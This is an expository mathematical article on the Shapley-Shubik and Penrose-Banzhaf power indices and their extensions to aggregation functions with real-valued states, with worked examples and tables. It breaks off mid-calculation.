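# Measuring the importance of agents in an aggregation system with the Shapley-Shubik and Penrose-Banzhaf indices

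## Power indices for yes-or-no votes

Many systems combine numbers from several sources into one number by a fixed rule. A grid operator merges several weather forecasts, a committee turns its members' proposed tax rates into one rate, and an engineer combines the fault levels of a machine's components into a fault level for the whole machine. The people, forecasts or components that supply the numbers are the agents of the system. If the rule treats them unequally, some agents matter more to the result than others, and it is often useful to know by how much. Kurz (2018) points out in *Importance in Systems with Interval Decisions* that a manufacturer may be able to leave out a component that has no importance, and that a very important agent is a natural target for bribery or attack.

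Voting theory offers the most developed way to measure an agent's importance. When each agent votes yes or no and the result is also yes or no, a power index assigns each agent a number for its influence on the result. The two best known are the Shapley-Shubik and Penrose-Banzhaf indices. Both depend only on the voting rule, not on the proposals or the agents' preferences, and both have extensions to systems with real-valued states.

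The British geneticist Lionel Penrose published the idea behind the Penrose-Banzhaf index in 1946, but it received little notice. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced a different index in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), which applied a tool from game theory to legislatures, including the US Congress. In *Values of Large Games, VI*, Mann and Shapley (1962) computed the Shapley-Shubik index for the 51 players of the US Electoral College and found a systematic bias in favour of the larger states. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented Penrose's measure while criticising the weighted voting on the Nassau County board in New York, where, by his account, three of the six members could never change a result.

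### Why weight is not power

Suppose four agents hold 5, 4, 3 and 1 votes, and a proposal passes with at least 7 votes in favour. The first three agents have equal power, and the fourth has none. Any two of the first three can pass a proposal together, since 5+4, 5+3 and 4+3 all reach 7. None of them can pass it alone or with only the fourth agent's help, since even 5+1 is only 6. If the importances add up to one, they must therefore be 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. Brooks, Šarčević and Volić (2022), in *Weighted Simple Games and the Topology of Simplicial Complexes*, give a more extreme example, with weights of 49, 49 and 2 and a threshold of 51. Any two agents can pass a proposal, so the agent with 2 votes has as much power as either agent with 49.

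Let N be the set of all n agents. A coalition is any subset S of N, here the set of agents who vote yes. A simple game is a function v that gives each coalition the value 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, under three conditions: the empty coalition loses, the coalition of all agents wins, and a winning coalition still wins when more agents join it. A simple game is weighted if there are weights w1, ..., wn and a quota q such that a coalition wins exactly when its members' weights add up to at least q. We write such a game as [q; w1, ..., wn], so the four-agent example is [7; 5,4,3,1].

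The same game can have many sets of weights. Kurz observes that [7; 5,4,3,1], [7; 4,4,4,1] and [2; 1,1,1,0] have the same winning coalitions and so are the same game, but only the last description makes the distribution of power obvious. Other simple games cannot be described by a single set of weights. Brooks and colleagues mention the US legislative system and the procedure for amending the Canadian constitution as examples. Such games can still be represented by a finite number of weighted games, where a coalition wins exactly when it wins in all of them.

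A swing for agent i is a losing coalition that becomes winning when i joins. A null agent, like the fourth agent above, has no swings. Two agents are equivalent if every coalition that contains neither of them wins with one added exactly when it wins with the other added. An agent is a dictator if it wins alone and all the other agents are null. An agent has the weaker power of veto if no coalition can win without it.

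### The two formulas

Both indices add up an agent's swings. They differ in how much each swing counts. The Penrose-Banzhaf index of agent i is

PBᵢ(v) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. The expression in square brackets is 1 if S is a swing for i and 0 if it is not. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such coalitions, so the index is simply the fraction of them that are swings. It is also a probability: the chance that agent i can change the outcome when every other agent tosses a fair coin to decide between yes and no. These chances need not add up to one over the agents. Dividing each of them by their total gives the normalised Penrose-Banzhaf index, which does.

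The Shapley-Shubik index of agent i runs over the same coalitions:

SSIᵢ(v) = Σ ( |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here |S| is the number of agents in S. The factor in front is the probability that, when all n agents are placed in a random order, the agents ahead of i are exactly the members of S. There are n! orders, and |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! of them meet this condition, because the agents ahead of i can be arranged in any order, and so can those behind it.

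The two indices differ in how likely they make each size of the coalition S. With coin tosses, about half of the other agents vote yes, so a very small or very large S is rare. In a random order, agent i is equally likely to be in any position, so every size of S from 0 to n − 1 has the same probability.

The game [4; 3,1,1,1,1] has one large agent and four small ones. The large agent wins with the support of any one small agent, and the four small agents win together without it. The swings of the large agent are therefore the sets of one, two or three small agents. There are 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 of these out of 16 sets, so its Penrose-Banzhaf index is 14/16 = 7/8. A small agent's only two swings are the large agent alone and the three other small agents together, so its index is 2/16 = 1/8. The indices sum to 7/8 + 4 · 1/8 = 11/8, so the normalised values are 7/11 for the large agent and 1/11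 for each small one.

For the Shapley-Shubik index, the factor is 1/20 when S has one or three members and 1/30 when it has two. The large agent gets 4/20 + 6/30 + 4/20 = 3/5. Each small agent gets 1/20 + 1/20 = 1/10.

| | Share of the votes | Shapley-Shubik | Penrose-Banzhaf | Penrose-Banzhaf, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large agent | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 7/8 ≈ 0.88 | 7/11 ≈ 0.64 |
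| Each small agent | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 | 1/10 = 0.10 | 1/8 ≈ 0.13 | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 |

Both indices put the large agent well above its share of the votes, and they nearly agree on how far. Small committees often look like this. Brooks and colleagues work out [8; 1,2,3,4,5], where the Shapley-Shubik indices are 8/120, 8/120, 28/120, 28/120 and 48/120 and the normalised Penrose-Banzhaf indices are 2/26, 2/26, 6/26, 6/26 and 10/26. No agent's two values differ by more than about 1.5 percentage points. (The agents with 1 and 2 votes have equal power here, as do those with 3 and 4.)

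The choice of index can matter a great deal. Consider a company with 1,000 shares, in which one shareholder owns 400, 600 others own one each, and 501 votes carry a motion. In a random order, the large shareholder has a swing whenever between 101 and 500 small shareholders stand ahead of it. This happens in 400 of 601 equally likely cases, so its Shapley-Shubik index is about 0.67. If the shareholders instead vote by coin toss, the number of small shareholders who vote yes is almost always within a few dozen of 300. The large shareholder then decides practically every vote, and its Penrose-Banzhaf index is 1 to many decimal places, normalised or not. Which index is appropriate depends on which coalitions one regards as likely.

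### The roll call and the last mover

Shapley and Shubik explained their index by imagining that the agents stand in a random order and vote yes one after another. The pivot is the agent whose vote turns the yes-voters into a winning coalition, and an agent's index is its probability of being the pivot. The result for [4; 3,1,1,1,1] follows quickly, because the large agent is the pivot if it stands second, third or fourth among the five, which has probability 3/5.

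The weak point of this story is that everybody votes yes. Shapley and Shubik suggested reading the order as a ranking from most to least enthusiastic, but critics from Luce and Raiffa in 1957 onwards found the set-up artificial. Felsenthal and Machover (1996), in *Alternative forms of the Shapley value and the Shapley-Shubik index*, agreed with the critics but defended the index with a better story. A clerk calls the agents in random order, and each votes yes or no. The pivot is the agent whose vote settles the result, either because the yes-voters now form a winning coalition or because too many agents have voted no for the proposal to pass. In [2; 1,1,1], for instance, if the first two agents both vote no, the second is the pivot, since the one remaining vote cannot reach the quota.

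If each agent votes yes with the same probability p, independently of the others, an agent's chance of being the pivot equals its Shapley-Shubik index for every p from 0 to 1. Mann and Shapley stated this without proof in the early 1960s. Felsenthal and Machover published the first proof, for p = 1/2, and noted that virtually the same argument covers any other p.

The large agent in [4; 3,1,1,1,1] shows how this can happen. If the clerk calls it first, its vote does not settle the outcome, because the four small agents can still outvote it. If called second, it settles the outcome only by agreeing with the small agent called before it, which has probability p² + r², where r = 1 − p is the probability of a no. The other positions work similarly.

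| Place of the large agent | Probability that its vote settles the result | All vote yes (p = 1) | Fair coins (p = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | p² + r² | 1 | 1/2 |
| Third | 2pr + p³ + r³ | 1 | 3/4 |
| Fourth | 1 − p³ − r³ + p⁴ + r⁴ | 1 | 7/8 |
| Fifth | 1 − p⁴ − r⁴ | 0 | 7/8 |

The entries sum to 3 for every p, although the individual entries change with p. The cubes cancel between the third and fourth rows, and the fourth powers cancel between the fourth and fifth, leaving p² + 2pr + r² + 2 = 3. Dividing by the five places gives 3/5.

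The general proof avoids such calculations. It uses a theorem that Shapley proved in 1953 about cooperative games, a wider class in which a coalition can be worth any number, not just 0 or 1. Only one way of scoring the agents in these games has four properties: the scores add up to the worth of the full coalition, null agents score zero, equivalent agents score the same, and an agent's score in the sum of two games is the sum of its scores in each. This is the Shapley value, and on simple games it is the Shapley-Shubik index. Felsenthal and Machover extended the roll call to all cooperative games by giving each agent credit for the worth that its yes creates or its no rules out. The average credit has all four properties. In a simple game, for example, every roll call has exactly one pivot, so the credits add up to one. The argument holds for every value of p, so the average credit is always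 the Shapley value.

The argument requires only that the votes be exchangeable, not independent. Votes are exchangeable if the probability that a particular set of agents votes yes depends only on how many agents are in the set. Hu derived this wider result in 2006, and Kurz and Napel (2018), in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, proved the converse, that without exchangeable votes the pivot probabilities differ from the Shapley-Shubik index in at least some games. For example, if two agents must both agree, but the first always votes yes and the second always votes no, the second agent is the pivot in either order. Its pivot probability is 1, while its Shapley-Shubik index is 1/2.

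Exchangeability is weaker than independence but still a strong assumption. A committee with lasting blocs violates it, because two members of one bloc are more likely to be the only yes-voters than two members of opposing blocs. *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index* (Haimanko, 2025) notes two other limits of the roll-call story. Many votes are secret or simultaneous, so no vote comes first or last, and in an open roll call the agents would have a reason to manoeuvre for a decisive place in the order. *An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions* (Kurz, Moyouwou and Touyem, 2019) points out that the independence from p disappears once agents have a third option, such as abstaining.

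The Penrose-Banzhaf index is the probability that the result is still open when agent i votes last, after all the other agents have voted by fair coin tosses. In the table above, this is the bottom entry in the column for fair coins, 7/8. The Shapley-Shubik index averages over all places in the voting order, not just the last.

Kurz describes both indices in terms of the range of results that are still possible. Before the roll call, the result can be 0 or 1, a range of length one, and the pivot's vote shrinks this to zero. The Shapley-Shubik index is the average amount by which an agent's vote shrinks the range, and the Penrose-Banzhaf index is the average distance an agent can move the result when it votes last. In a yes-or-no vote, each reduction or distance is either 0 or 1. Both interpretations still make sense with real-valued states, where these amounts can also lie anywhere between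 0 and 1.

### Axioms for the two indices

An index can also be characterized by axioms, a set of properties that only that index satisfies in full. Pradeep Dubey gave four such axioms for the Shapley-Shubik index in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1975). Efficiency means that the indices of all agents add up to one. Symmetry means that equivalent agents have the same index, and the null property means that a null agent has index zero. The fourth axiom, transfer, applies to any two games u and v with the same agents. A coalition wins in the game "u or v" if it wins in at least one of the two, and in the game "u and v" if it wins in both. Transfer requires that an agent's indices in u and v add up to the same total as its indices in "u or v" and "u and v". This axiom replaces Shapley's condition on adding games, which is of no use here because a coalition that wins in both u and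 v would be worth 2 in the sum, so the sum would not be a simple game.

Suppose there are three agents. In u, agents 1 and 2 have to agree and agent 3 is null; in v, agents 1 and 3 have to agree and agent 2 is null. A proposal passes in "u or v" if agent 1 and at least one other agent support it, and in "u and v" if all three do. Agent 1's Shapley-Shubik index is 1/2 in both u and v, 2/3 in "u or v" and 1/3 in "u and v", so both pairs sum to 1. Its Penrose-Banzhaf index is 1/2 in both u and v, 3/4 in "u or v" and 1/4 in "u and v", so both pairs again sum to 1. Its normalised Penrose-Banzhaf index is also 1/2 in both u and v, but it is 3/5 in "u or v" and 1/3 in "u and v", which sum to only 14/15. The normalised index lacks the transfer property because its values are forced to add up to one.

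It is not hard to see why the four axioms leave only one index. Start with a unanimity game, in which a coalition wins exactly when it contains all t members of some fixed group. Agents outside the group are null and get zero. The members are equivalent, so they share the total of one equally and get 1/t each. Every other simple game is a chain of unanimity games joined by "or", one for each of its smallest winning coalitions, and repeated use of transfer expresses the index of the whole through the indices of unanimity games. For the large agent in [4; 3,1,1,1,1] the calculation is

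4 · 1/2 − 6 · 1/3 + 4 · 1/4 − 1/5 − 1/5 = 3/5.

The Penrose-Banzhaf index also satisfies transfer, so the same calculation works with different values for the unanimity games. In the unanimity game of a group of t agents, a member has a swing if the other t − 1 members all vote yes, which happens with probability 1/2ᵗ⁻¹. The sum becomes 4 · 1/2 − 6 · 1/4 + 4 · 1/8 − 1/16 − 1/16 = 7/8. The two indices therefore differ only in the value they assign to each member of the group in these games. The Shapley-Shubik index assigns 1/t, and the Penrose-Banzhaf index assigns 1/2ᵗ⁻¹, which is much smaller when t is large.

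This also explains the axioms that Dubey and Shapley gave for the Penrose-Banzhaf index in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979). They kept symmetry, the null property and transfer, but replaced efficiency with the requirement that the indices of all agents add up to the total number of swings in the game, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹ if one measures the index as a probability. The characterisation is correct but not very persuasive, because the replacement axiom already refers to swings, and the axioms are meant to justify counting them. A later paper, *The axiom of equivalence to individual power and the Banzhaf index*, avoids this problem by requiring instead that the combined power of any two agents in any game equal the power of some single agent in some game. Its other axioms are transfer, symmetry, a positivity condition and a dummy axiom, under which a null agent has power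 0 and a dictator has power 1.

Malawski calls transfer mathematically convenient but without a natural interpretation. Haimanko's paper has an equivalent version with a clearer meaning. If one turns some losing coalitions into winning ones, the change in each agent's power depends only on which coalitions these are, and not on the rest of the game. One can still ask why power should behave like this.

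Efficiency is the more serious point of dispute, since the two lists of axioms differ on it. Felsenthal and Machover argue that "power" can mean either an agent's influence over whether proposals pass or its expected share of a fixed prize that goes to the winning side. They prefer the Shapley-Shubik index for shares of the prize, which should add up to one, and the Penrose-Banzhaf index for influence, which has no fixed total. Haimanko adds that if the total is simply set to one, it is doubtful whether an agent's influence in one game can be compared with its influence in another.

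Haimanko's answer derives the Shapley-Shubik index without assuming efficiency or symmetry. It uses transfer, the dummy axiom and a condition about agents who drop out. Suppose no agent has a veto, and one non-null agent, picked at random, becomes inactive, so that only coalitions that can win without it still win. An agent's Shapley-Shubik index in the original game equals its average index in the games that remain, counted as zero when the agent itself drops out. In [4; 3,1,1,1,1], the large agent's index is 3/5. If it drops out, it gets 0. If a small agent drops out, the game becomes [4; 3,1,1,1], where the large agent's index is 3/4, so the average is (0 + 4 · 3/4) / 5 = 3/5. The Penrose-Banzhaf index does not have this property, since the large agent's average is 0.7, against 7/8 in the original game. Haimanko needs the condition to hold only in some games, at least one for each agent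 and each possible set of non-null agents, and efficiency then follows. Someone who measures influence and distrusts a fixed total can therefore still arrive at the Shapley-Shubik index, but only by accepting that influence should stay the same on average when a random agent drops out, which is not true of the coin-toss notion of influence.

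## Describing the system as an aggregation function

To measure importance in a system with real-valued states, one must first identify the agents, the interval their states come from, and the single number that is the outcome. For a committee that sets a tax rate, the agents are its members, the interval might be 10% to 50%, and the outcome is the rate the committee adopts. A committee that divides a budget between schools, roads and hospitals does not fit this description, because its outcome is several numbers.

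The next step is to rescale the states and the outcome to the interval from 0 to 1. A value x from an interval [a, b] becomes (x − a)/(b − a), so if tax rates range from 10% to 50%, a proposed rate of 30% becomes (30 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 0.5.

The choice of interval can affect the result if the agents have different ranges. Suppose the outcome is the average of two states, but the first agent can name any number from 0 to 100 and the second only numbers from 40 to 60. The outcome then lies between 20 and 80. If we rescale each quantity to its own interval, the rule becomes (5/6)x₁ + (1/6)x₂, since the first agent can move the outcome five times as far. If the second agent can name any number from 0 to 100 but seldom leaves the middle, its interval is still [0, 100] and the rule stays (x₁ + x₂)/2.

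Rescaling can also change the form of a rule. As Marichal notes in *Behavioral Analysis of Aggregation in Multicriteria Decision Aid*, weighted means, maxima and medians keep their form when every state and the outcome go through the same linear rescaling. A geometric mean does not keep its form when, for example, a scale from 1 to 5 is rescaled to the interval from 0 to 1. The geometric mean of 1 and 5 is √5 ≈ 2.24, which rescales to 0.31, but the geometric mean of the rescaled states 0 and 1 is 0. With such a rule, one has to compute the outcome on the original scale and then rescale it.

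### The conditions and what they are for

After rescaling, the system is a function f that turns n numbers between 0 and 1 into one such number. It is an aggregation function if it meets two conditions:

- f is monotone, which means that the outcome never falls when an agent's state rises.
- f(0,...,0) = 0 and f(1,...,1) = 1.

Alonso, Montes and Diaz-Vazquez (2026), in *On the formal definition of average function for interval data*, describe this as the commonly accepted definition. Kurz also requires continuity, so that the outcome never jumps, while Kurz and colleagues do not. A simple game meets the same two conditions with only the states 0 and 1, and there are intermediate versions with any finite number of levels.

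Monotonicity is the most important condition on f. When only some agents have announced their states, the lowest possible outcome occurs if all the others choose 0 and the highest if they all choose 1, so two evaluations of f give the whole range. Monotonicity also keeps importances from being negative and ensures that the averages over all possible states exist. Kurz and colleagues prove that these averages exist by averaging over one agent at a time. This works because a monotone function of one variable always has an integral, and the result is still monotone in the other variables.

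The conditions f(0,...,0) = 0 and f(1,...,1) = 1 make the importances add up to one. Before the first announcement, the possible outcomes range from 0 to 1, and after the last, only one remains. The agents' reductions in this range therefore sum to f(1,...,1) − f(0,...,0) = 1 in every order. If the outcome could only range from 0.2 to 0.7, the reductions would sum to 0.5, and one would have to rescale the outcome separately.

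Continuity guarantees that every value between the lowest and highest possible outcomes can occur. It also ensures that the normalised last-mover measure is defined. This measure divides each agent's average power to move the outcome by the total for all agents, so the total must not be zero. The total can be zero for a discontinuous rule, such as the rule for two or more agents that gives 1 if every state is exactly 1, and 0 otherwise. If the states are spread evenly over [0, 1], the probability that all the other agents are at exactly 1 is zero, which makes every agent's average zero, and therefore the total. Kurz proves that the total is positive if f is continuous. Some agent can move the outcome for some states of the others, and by continuity it can also do so for all nearby states, which together have a positive probability. The measure is also defined for many discontinuous rules,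 such as a grant that an agency pays in full once the average score reaches 0.6.

An aggregation function does not have to be an average. In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy defined an average as any function whose value always lies between its smallest and largest inputs. Alonso and colleagues show that a monotone function meets this condition exactly when f(x,...,x) = x. The product of two states is an aggregation function that fails this test, since two agents at 1/2 produce 1/4.

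### Four common rules

A weighted mean, w₁x₁ + ... + wₙxₙ with weights that sum to one, suits a grid operator who trusts some weather forecasts more than others. The maximum suits fault levels if a machine is as faulty as its worst component. A product of powers, such as x₁x₂²x₃³, gives a high outcome only if all the states are high. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) compares rules like this product to a logical "and", and rules like the maximum to a logical "or". For example, if the states are the probabilities that independent parts work, their product is the probability that all the parts work.

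To find a weighted median, one lists the states from lowest to highest and adds up the agents' weights until the sum reaches half of the total. The outcome is the state at that point, or, if the sum is exactly half, the value halfway between that state and the next. The weighted median suits expert estimates when the experts differ in competence, because one wild guess cannot move the outcome far. It also extends a yes-or-no voting rule.

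The four rules treat the same agents differently. Suppose a large agent with weight 3 reports 0.9, and four small agents with weight 1 each report 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The product uses the weights as exponents, while the maximum does not depend on them.

| Rule | Outcome | Outcome if the large agent reports 0 | Outcome if it reports 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 |
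| Product of powers | 0.0017 | 0 | 0.0024 |
| Weighted median | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Under the weighted mean, the large agent can move the outcome by 3/7 ≈ 0.43 whatever the others report, so Marichal considers weighted means suitable only when the inputs do not interact. Under the other three rules, how far the large agent can move the outcome depends on the small agents' states, so a single number for its importance has to be an average over those states.

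Sometimes the states are grades for which only the order has meaning. Rules built from minima and maxima, such as the median, are then safer because they keep their form under any increasing rescaling, as *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (2009) explains. The importances may still depend on the spacing of the grades between 0 and 1, since both indices are averages of distances.

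### Null agents, dictators and equivalent agents

Kurz carries over three kinds of agent from simple games. An agent is null if changing its state never changes the outcome, whatever the others do. It is a dictator if the outcome depends on its state alone, so all the other agents are null. The outcome can differ from the dictator's state. For example, under f = x₁², the first agent is a dictator, but a state of 0.5 produces an outcome of 0.25. Two agents are equivalent if swapping their states never changes the outcome.

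In a weighted mean, an agent is null exactly when its weight is zero, and two agents are equivalent exactly when their weights are equal. In a weighted median, as in voting, agents with very different weights can be equivalent. For example, with weights of 49, 49 and 2, the outcome is always the middle state. A null agent can also appear in the formula. In the rule max(x₁, x₁x₂), the second agent is null because x₁x₂ is never larger than x₁, so the outcome is always x₁.

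### What goes wrong without monotonicity

Kurz and colleagues give an example with three agents who vote yes or no. The winning coalitions are {1}, {1,3} and {1,2,3}, so agent 1 wins alone but loses if only agent 2 joins. The usual formula for the Shapley-Shubik index gives 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3 for agents 1, 2 and 3. (The paper mistakenly gives −1/3 for agent 2.) The values still sum to one, but a negative number makes no sense as a measure of an agent's importance.

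A second problem is that the states 0 and 1 may no longer produce the extreme outcomes. Alonso and colleagues describe a rule for two agents that returns the larger state if both states lie in the same half of [0, 1], and the smaller state otherwise. If the first agent is at 0.2, the second agent can raise the outcome to 0.5 by choosing 0.5, even though choosing either 0 or 1 gives 0.2. If the first agent's state is spread evenly over [0, 1], the second agent can move the outcome by 5/8 on average, while a calculation that uses only 0 and 1 gives 1/2.

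Some useful rules are not monotone. The mode, or most frequent value, of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 is 3, but if both ones rise to 2, the mode falls to 2. Wilkin and Beliakov (2014), in *Weakly monotone averaging functions*, point out that image filters violate monotonicity for good reason, since a pixel much brighter than its neighbours is often noise and should not brighten the result. They propose a weaker condition, that the outcome must not fall when all the inputs rise by the same amount. This condition is not enough for measuring importance, which depends on what happens when one agent's input changes and the others stay fixed.

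### A test that fails

It is easy to mistake a non-monotone rule for a monotone one. Kurz gives the example of a model of opinion change studied in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002). Each agent starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. In every round, it replaces its opinion with the average of all opinions within a distance ε of its own, including its own. The opinions stop changing after a finite number of rounds. Kurz treats the starting opinions as the states and the final position as the outcome, and considers it easy to check that this gives an aggregation function, except possibly for continuity.

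The check fails, first because the final position may be several numbers. If ε = 0.2 and two agents start at 0 and 1, they never influence each other, so both stay where they are. One therefore has to choose a single number as the outcome. *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* (Kurz, 2013) suggests several options, including the median of the final opinions. But the median and the other obvious choices are not monotone, as these examples with ε = 0.2 show.

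| Outcome chosen | Starting opinions | Outcome | Change | New outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's final opinion | 0, 0.2 | 0.1 | Second agent rises to 0.21 | 0 |
| Median of final opinions | 0, 0, 0.2 | 0.067 | Third agent rises to 0.21 | 0 |
| Mean of final opinions | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.260 | Second agent rises to 0.21 | 0.253 |
| Largest final opinion | 0, 0.21 | 0.21 | First agent rises to 0.01 | 0.11 |

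In the first row, the two agents are just close enough to meet halfway. When the second agent starts slightly higher, it is out of reach, and the first agent stays at 0. The results in the other rows also occur because a small rise brings an agent into or out of another agent's reach. The outcome jumps at that point, so continuity fails too. None of Kurz's theorems relies on this example.

### What to do with a rule that is not monotone

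In the simplest case, an agent's scale is reversed, so the outcome never rises when the agent's state x rises. Replacing x with 1 − x makes the rule monotone in that agent's state. This does not help with the opinion model, where a rise in an agent's state can raise or lower the outcome.

Another option is a different outcome or a simpler model. In the classical model of consensus formation, which Hegselmann and Krause also cover, the agents average with fixed weights, regardless of how far apart their opinions are. If the opinions settle, each final opinion is a weighted mean of the starting opinions, which is an aggregation function.

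One can also keep the rule and find the true highest and lowest outcomes, instead of setting states to 1 and 0. Importances then cannot be negative, because fixing one more state never widens the range of possible outcomes. In the three-agent voting example, if the agents vote by fair coin toss, fixing their states reduces the true range by an average of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 respectively. The correction can be large. For example, suppose the opinion model has two agents and ε = 0.2, the outcome is the first agent's final opinion, and that agent's starting opinion is uniformly distributed over [0, 1]. Comparing the outcomes only when the second agent's state is 0 and when it is 1 gives an average distance of 0.02, because opinions that extreme are usually too far from the first agent's to influence it. The average distance between the true highest and lowest outcomes is 0.18.

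This approach requires searching for the extremes, which can take a long time with many agents. The transfer property also no longer holds in general, because two rules may reach their highest values at different states. If these drawbacks are too serious, one can use a measure that does not depend on extremes, such as the share of the outcome's variance that comes from an agent's state.

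## Two measures of importance for real-valued states

For real-valued states, the roll-call measure φ generalises the Shapley-Shubik index. It is the average amount by which an agent narrows the range of possible outcomes. The last-mover measure ψ̃ generalises the Penrose-Banzhaf index and is the average distance that an agent can move the outcome when it speaks last. Both standard definitions assume that the states are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

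### The roll-call measure

Suppose three committee members each propose a tax rate between 10% and 50%, and the committee adopts the median. Members 1, 2 and 3 want 38%, 18% and 26%, and a clerk calls them in that order.

| Announcement | Outcomes still possible | Length of the range | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% to 50% | 40 points | |
| Member 1: 38% | 10% to 50% | 40 points | 0 |
| Member 2: 18% | 18% to 38% | 20 points | 20 points |
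| Member 3: 26% | 26% | 0 | 20 points |

The first announcement excludes nothing, since the other two members can still agree on any rate and outvote the first. After the second announcement, the median must lie between the two announced rates. On the scale from 0 to 1, the three cuts are 0, 1/2 and 1/2. Unlike in a yes-or-no vote, where one agent always makes the whole cut, several agents can share it here, and an agent can move both ends of the range at once.

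*Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* (2014), which introduced the measure, credits each excluded outcome only to the first agent whose announcement excludes it. With finitely many possible outcomes, one would count the excluded ones, but with an interval, one measures the length of the excluded part.

The cuts depend on the order. If member 3 speaks second instead of member 2, the range shrinks to 26% to 38%, a cut of 28 points. Over all six orders, the average cuts for members 1, 2 and 3 are 0.27, 0.32 and 0.42 on the scale from 0 to 1. Member 3 has the largest average only because its proposal is the median in this example. To remove the effect of the particular proposals, the roll-call measure also averages over all possible states, which gives each member 1/3.

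In general, let B be the set of agents who speak before agent i, and A the set of those who speak after it. Setting everyone who has not yet spoken to 1 or to 0 gives the two ends of the range, so the definition is

φᵢ(f) = (1/n!) · Σ ∫ { [f(x_B, 1, 1_A) − f(x_B, 0, 0_A)] − [f(x_B, xᵢ, 1_A) − f(x_B, xᵢ, 0_A)] } dx₁ … dxₙ.

The sum runs over all n! orders, and the integral averages over all states. In each f, the first entry contains the announced states of the agents in B, the second is agent i's state, and the third sets all the agents in A to 1 or to 0. The first square bracket is the length of the range before agent i announces its state, and the second is the length afterwards.

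Suppose a machine has three independent parts and runs only if all of them work. Supplier 1 makes one part, which works with probability x₁. Supplier 2 makes the other two, each of which works with probability x₂. The machine runs with probability f = x₁x₂². The lowest possible value of f stays at 0 until both suppliers have announced their states, so the first announcement moves only the upper end of the range of possible values. If supplier 1 announces first, the upper end falls from 1 to x₁, and supplier 2's announcement then removes the remaining range of length x₁. If supplier 2 announces first, the upper end falls to x₂².

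| | Cut by supplier 1 | Cut by supplier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier 1 speaks first | 1 − x₁, on average 1/2 | x₁, on average 1/2 |
| Supplier 2 speaks first | x₂², on average 1/3 | 1 − x₂², on average 2/3 |
| Average over both orders | 5/12 | 7/12 |

So φ = (5/12, 7/12). Supplier 2 is more important, but not twice as important, although it makes twice as many parts.

### The last-mover measure

For the second measure, all agents except i fix their states first. Agent i then moves its own state from 0 to 1, and the measure is the average change in the outcome:

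ψ̃ᵢ(f) = ∫ [f(x with xᵢ = 1) − f(x with xᵢ = 0)] dx.

Here the integral averages over the states of the other n − 1 agents.

In the machine example, supplier 1 can move the outcome between 0 and x₂², an average distance of 1/3. Supplier 2 can move it between 0 and x₁, an average distance of 1/2. So ψ̃ = (1/3, 1/2). Dividing these values by their sum, 5/6, gives the normalised last-mover measure ψ = (2/5, 3/5).

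Grabisch, Marichal, Mesiar and Pap had already defined this measure in section 10.3 of *Aggregation Functions* (2009), which Kurz cites for it. *Measuring the interactions among variables of functions over the unit hypercube* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2009) extends the Penrose-Banzhaf index differently. It finds the linear function closest to f and takes the coefficient of xᵢ as agent i's importance, so the importance also depends on the values of f between the extremes. For yes-or-no votes, the same procedure gives the Penrose-Banzhaf index.

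### One formula for both measures

Both measures follow from one quantity, the coalition range C(f,T). This is the average distance that the agents in a coalition T can move the outcome by acting together:

C(f,T) = ∫ [f(1_T, x₋T) − f(0_T, x₋T)] dx.

The agents in T all choose 1 in the first term and all choose 0 in the second, while the states x₋T of the other agents are random. The empty coalition has a range of 0 and the coalition of all agents has a range of 1. When an agent joins T, the highest outcome T can reach never falls and the lowest never rises, so C never falls.

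The last-mover measure is the coalition range of a single agent, ψ̃ᵢ(f) = C(f,{i}).

For the roll-call measure, look at the moment just before agent i speaks. Let S be the set of agents behind it in the order. The agents who have not spoken are then i and the members of S, so the range has an average length of C(f, S ∪ {i}). Once agent i has spoken, only the members of S remain, and the average length is C(f,S). Agent i's average cut is the difference between the two. The number of orders in which exactly the members of S come after i is |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)!, so

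φᵢ(f) = Σ ( |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · [C(f, S ∪ {i}) − C(f,S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. This is the formula for the Shapley-Shubik index with C in place of the simple game v. In other words, φ is the Shapley value of a cooperative game in which each coalition T is worth C(f,T). (S now contains the agents behind i instead of those ahead of it, but the weights are the same, because a random order read backwards is still a random order.)

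For f = x₁x₂², the coalition ranges are C(f,{1}) = 1/3, C(f,{2}) = 1/2 and C(f,{1,2}) = 1. The formula gives

φ₁ = 1/2 · 1/3 + 1/2 · (1 − 1/2) = 5/12,

φ₂ = 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · (1 − 1/3) = 7/12,

as before.

Now suppose a third supplier adds three more parts to the machine, so that f = x₁x₂²x₃³. A nonempty coalition can force the outcome down to 0 or raise it to the product of the other suppliers' factors. Since x₁, x₂² and x₃³ average 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the coalition's average range is the product of these averages for the suppliers outside it.

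| Coalition | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(f,T) | 1/12 | 1/8 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The first three entries are ψ̃. They sum to 3/8, so ψ = (2/9, 3/9, 4/9). With three agents, the weights in the Shapley formula are 1/3 when S has no members or two, and 1/6 when it has one. For supplier 1 this gives

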